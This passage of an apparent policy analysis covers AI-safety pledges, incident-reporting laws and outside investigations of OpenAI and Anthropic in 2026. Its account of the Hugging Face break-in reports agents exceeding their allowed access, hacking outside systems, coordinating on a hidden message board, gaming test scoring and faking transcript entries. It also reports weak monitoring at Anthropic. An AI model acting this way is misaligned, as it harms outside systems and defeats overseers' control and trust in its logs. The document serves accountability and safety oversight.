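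The case against is stronger, especially for the reporting pledge. None of the three laws requires a company to reward outsiders for finding flaws, so none covers that pledge's main subject. The laws overlap more with the sharing pledge, but only on what companies tell governments. They don't require a developer to warn rivals about a jailbreak, and they mostly apply after harm has occurred.

Many signatories also fall outside the new laws. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has no duty to report under New York's law, and a company that adapts other firms' models may never reach the computing thresholds. It would be odd if a law that doesn't apply to a company released it from its promise.

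The federal framework can't have triggered the clause either, because the order calls it voluntary. A company that argued otherwise would have to claim the framework is really mandatory, which the administration denies.

It is also unclear how long the state laws will last. In December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to override or penalize state AI regulation that the administration considers burdensome. The law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps to carry it out. The 2023 text doesn't say whether a lapsed pledge would revive if a court struck down the law that replaced it.

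A national reporting rule would strengthen the case for the pledges' expiry. On November 12, 2026, Trump's AI task force discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It did not adopt any. But even a strict federal rule would leave the reporting pledge in place unless the rule also covered rewards for outsiders.

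### The planned US information center

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), a permanent channel for warnings about AI. Banking and other industries already have such centers, which companies use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

The AI center has made little visible progress. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Andersen wanted to avoid a government body that ran parallel to the industry's own efforts. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's existing center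 (IT-ISAC), suggests using the centers that industries already have.

The June executive order, which doesn't mention the AI-ISAC, created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the group would bring AI developers together with the operators of essential services. The White House didn't say which developers had joined.

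The clearinghouse may have taken over some of the center's intended work, but it deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in other software. If a Claude model discovers a bug in a hospital's records system, the clearinghouse could make sure the right people hear about it and other companies don't waste time on the same bug. But the order doesn't give the clearinghouse a clear role in handling a jailbreak in Claude itself.

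Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the White House's AI task force does not include CISA, which has long worked with operators of essential services. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with those operators without CISA.

The other, more urgent problem is that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical details of cyberattacks, will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it. The law also contains the antitrust exemption that supporters of the Banks–Schiff bill cite as a precedent. If it lapses, a developer's lawyers may want to review warnings that they would previously have let engineers send immediately. Even now, the law covers information such as the network addresses behind an attack, but probably not a warning that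 a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had made the sharing pledge in 2023.

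The signatories also promised outside testing "where appropriate", a phrase close to the "as appropriate" in the 2023 pledge. They set no common limits on risk and no deadline for the alerts, so a company could take three months to tell the other signatories about a serious incident without clearly breaking its promise.

The Paris Call adds little to what the companies must already tell California or the EU about incidents that the new laws cover. It could matter more to Canada, which receives no reports under those laws and would otherwise depend on a company or another government choosing to inform it.

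## What did outside investigators learn in 2026?

In 2026, outside investigators looked inside OpenAI and Anthropic and learned things at both companies that were missing from the public record. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, made most of these findings public. The companies had invited METR and could remove confidential details from what it published.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

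Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skills broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had intended the agents to stay off the internet and work separately.

The table shows who told whom about the break-in and the events around it.

| Date | Who told whom | What they disclosed |
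|---|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI told JFrog, a software company | OpenAI's agents had found a security vulnerability in JFrog's software |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public | AI agents of unknown origin had broken in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | Nothing; it asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 20 | OpenAI told Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
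| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | Its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test |
| July 28 | OpenAI told the public | The models had also used accounts on four other services |
| August 5 | OpenAI researchers told a security conference | Agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems first |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR each told the public | Detailed accounts of the incident |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI (2026) publicly identified the model five days later and added the other four accounts in an update. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covered the conference talk. The technical report OpenAI published in August gives the dates of its private contacts.

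Tom's Hardware put the delay in telling Hugging Face at ten days. By OpenAI's dates, it was nine days from the start of the break-in, and for most of that time OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was apparently unaware of the outside hack until Hugging Face disclosed it.

However, people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May a team there noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over part of its systems. It made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, four days before the break-in.

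OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July outage hadn't known about the message board or understood its significance. This matters for the sharing pledge because a company can't warn its rivals about a danger its own security leaders haven't heard of. A warning in May might have been useful, since other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

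### Who warned rivals and the authorities?

The public record shows that OpenAI notified the companies affected by its agents, but it doesn't show that OpenAI privately warned other developers or reported the incident to a regulator.

OpenAI's account of its initial response names Hugging Face, JFrog and other affected services, but no rival developer or regulator. OpenAI may still have sent a warning through the Frontier Model Forum, whose exchanges are confidential.

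Hugging Face made the only documented report to law enforcement, before it knew who was responsible. A White House official later said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, according to a news story republished by Ted Lieu's office. Kratsios's own staff could have briefed him, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI alerted the government.

LawAI, a legal research group, thought it "far from clear" that state laws required OpenAI to report the break-in. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the industry has no formal incident-reporting process of its own.

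Rivals could learn of the danger by July 21 at the latest, when OpenAI issued a public statement. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The timing suggests that OpenAI's statement prompted the search. If so, the public disclosure did what the sharing pledge was meant to do, and it also reached developers outside the Frontier Model Forum.

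Hugging Face also complained that safeguards on other developers' leading commercial models blocked its attempt to analyze the attack, because the logs contained real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identified the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and said it was passing its feedback to the companies concerned. Most bug bounties have no obvious category for reporting a safeguard that stops a victim from investigating an attack.

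### What METR added to OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI said that models "hyperfocused" on solving the test broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. It didn't mention that the agents had worked together on a message board.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) added several things to OpenAI's first account:

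- About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.
- The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had an impossible task and were looking for a way to make a fake solution pass.
- Agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, partly to help their "peers".
- At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small tests.

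OpenAI's researchers described the message board at the August conference, before METR reported on it. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, didn't mention the board, though the company probably knew about it by then. Early on July 20, its staff had disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. The omission isn't good evidence of concealment, because OpenAI called its findings preliminary and published them only two days after the alert that started its investigation. But it does show that outsiders may learn little from an early statement, even when a company discloses quickly.

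OpenAI's and METR's August reports appear to conflict over the faked entries. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two organizations may have meant different things by tampering. METR saw agents fake the result of a command as it ran, but found no case of an agent successfully rewriting an existing record. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not ask about the difference.

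#### The limits of six days

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, all about the agents' behavior rather than the company's. METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company investigated the incident, or whether its planned fixes would help. It therefore did not check the dates on which OpenAI says it notified others or assess the missed warnings in May and June.

METR was originally supposed to visit only once. During its first two visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR estimated that it ultimately had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. It revised its findings substantially after each return visit, so a two-day investigation would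 have given the public a poorer account that was still labeled "independent".

Nobody could read so much material in six days, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several of its mistakes and found that it was often biased in favor of the agents it was reviewing. They noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have detected any.

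### What Anthropic's public reports left out

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of a report on the risks from its models. The report concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low.

METR staff read the unredacted version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A more capable model could therefore remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low.

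Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version has an appendix on that monitoring, including a section on important limitations, but even a careful reader could come away with too favorable a view.

Wang and colleagues' scores may be too low for companies that kept promises without saying so, but METR's review shows that unpublished evidence can also count against a company. An outsider who sees only the public documents can't tell whether the missing evidence would help or hurt a company's assessment.

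Because the examples remain unpublished, readers of the review can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was than it looked. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. METR's reviewers also depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down, because they read a report and did not examine the monitoring system itself.

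#### The incident Anthropic had missed

Sometimes a company's publications are incomplete because the company doesn't know the facts. Anthropic's July search for unauthorized access missed a set of transcripts, which its staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts recorded a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the fourth incident in September. By then, Anthropic had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It said it had notified all affected parties, though the notice for the January incident must have come at least six months late.

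Anthropic's own staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, because an outsider was about to look at the records. Some of the benefit of outside investigations may come from how companies prepare for them, which wouldn't appear in the investigators' published reports.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR's investigation at OpenAI also became part of a dispute over three firings. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that the company had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

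OpenAI gave its account a week later, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't specify what the researchers had shared or with whom.

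The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials.

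Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR can still send it something the company's rules forbid, and a company can enforce a sensible rule more strictly against people whose work has embarrassed it. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, who had approved it, and what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed.

In their letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reported this concern about a "chilling" effect on employees.

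Such an effect would hurt outside evaluators, because they can't learn everything from documents. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during its investigation. Several people told the team that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, before the period METR was investigating. Another said that training agents to work together might explain some of their behavior. An employee afraid of being fired might answer only the exact question, and the evaluator might never realize there was more to learn.

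One disputed case isn't enough to tell whether this is happening. Other OpenAI employees may know more about the firings than the public does. They may have concluded that the three broke a clear, easy-to-follow rule, or that talking to METR is dangerous. An anonymous staff survey, or reports from evaluators on whether people have become more guarded, would be better evidence.

### Who sets the terms of access?

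Neither 2023 pledge requires a company to give outside investigators access, so a company could refuse METR's requests without breaking either. A safe harbor wouldn't have helped METR much either, because permission to test a chatbot doesn't include access to internal records.

METR's three main investigations of the past few months had quite different terms.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November |
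|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agents' behavior in the Hugging Face break-in | Risks from misalignment | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and the risks |
| What METR saw | Transcripts and messages, plus interviews with staff | The unredacted risk report only | The unredacted risk report and extensive other private data |
| What the company could do | Remove non-public information | Remove anything or block publication | Remove non-public information |
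| What it removed | Some details, including how the main model was trained | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing from it. It removed far more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quoted the company as saying the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers. Although METR saw much more in November than it had in October, readers could check much less of its reasoning.

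Readers at least learned that some information had been withheld. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

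Anthropic's terms have become more generous. On October 15, the company announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and office space. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

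Companies also choose their investigators and influence what they study. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and asked it to add a question about whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behavior. In July, METR had proposed a broader kind of inquiry that would trace misbehavior back to a model's training and assess the planned remedies. METR acknowledged that such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

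Access is voluntary, so a company can effectively end it by not inviting the investigators back. METR takes no payment from companies for this work, although OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the August investigation. But METR needs the companies' cooperation. It acknowledged that while drafting and editing the August report, it had considered that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. METR said this had affected some of its judgment calls, but it stood by its conclusions.

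After the break-in, a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the Trump administration to investigate with help from independent auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Investigators appointed by the government would depend less on OpenAI's goodwill because they wouldn't need its invitation, but they would need legal power to demand its records.
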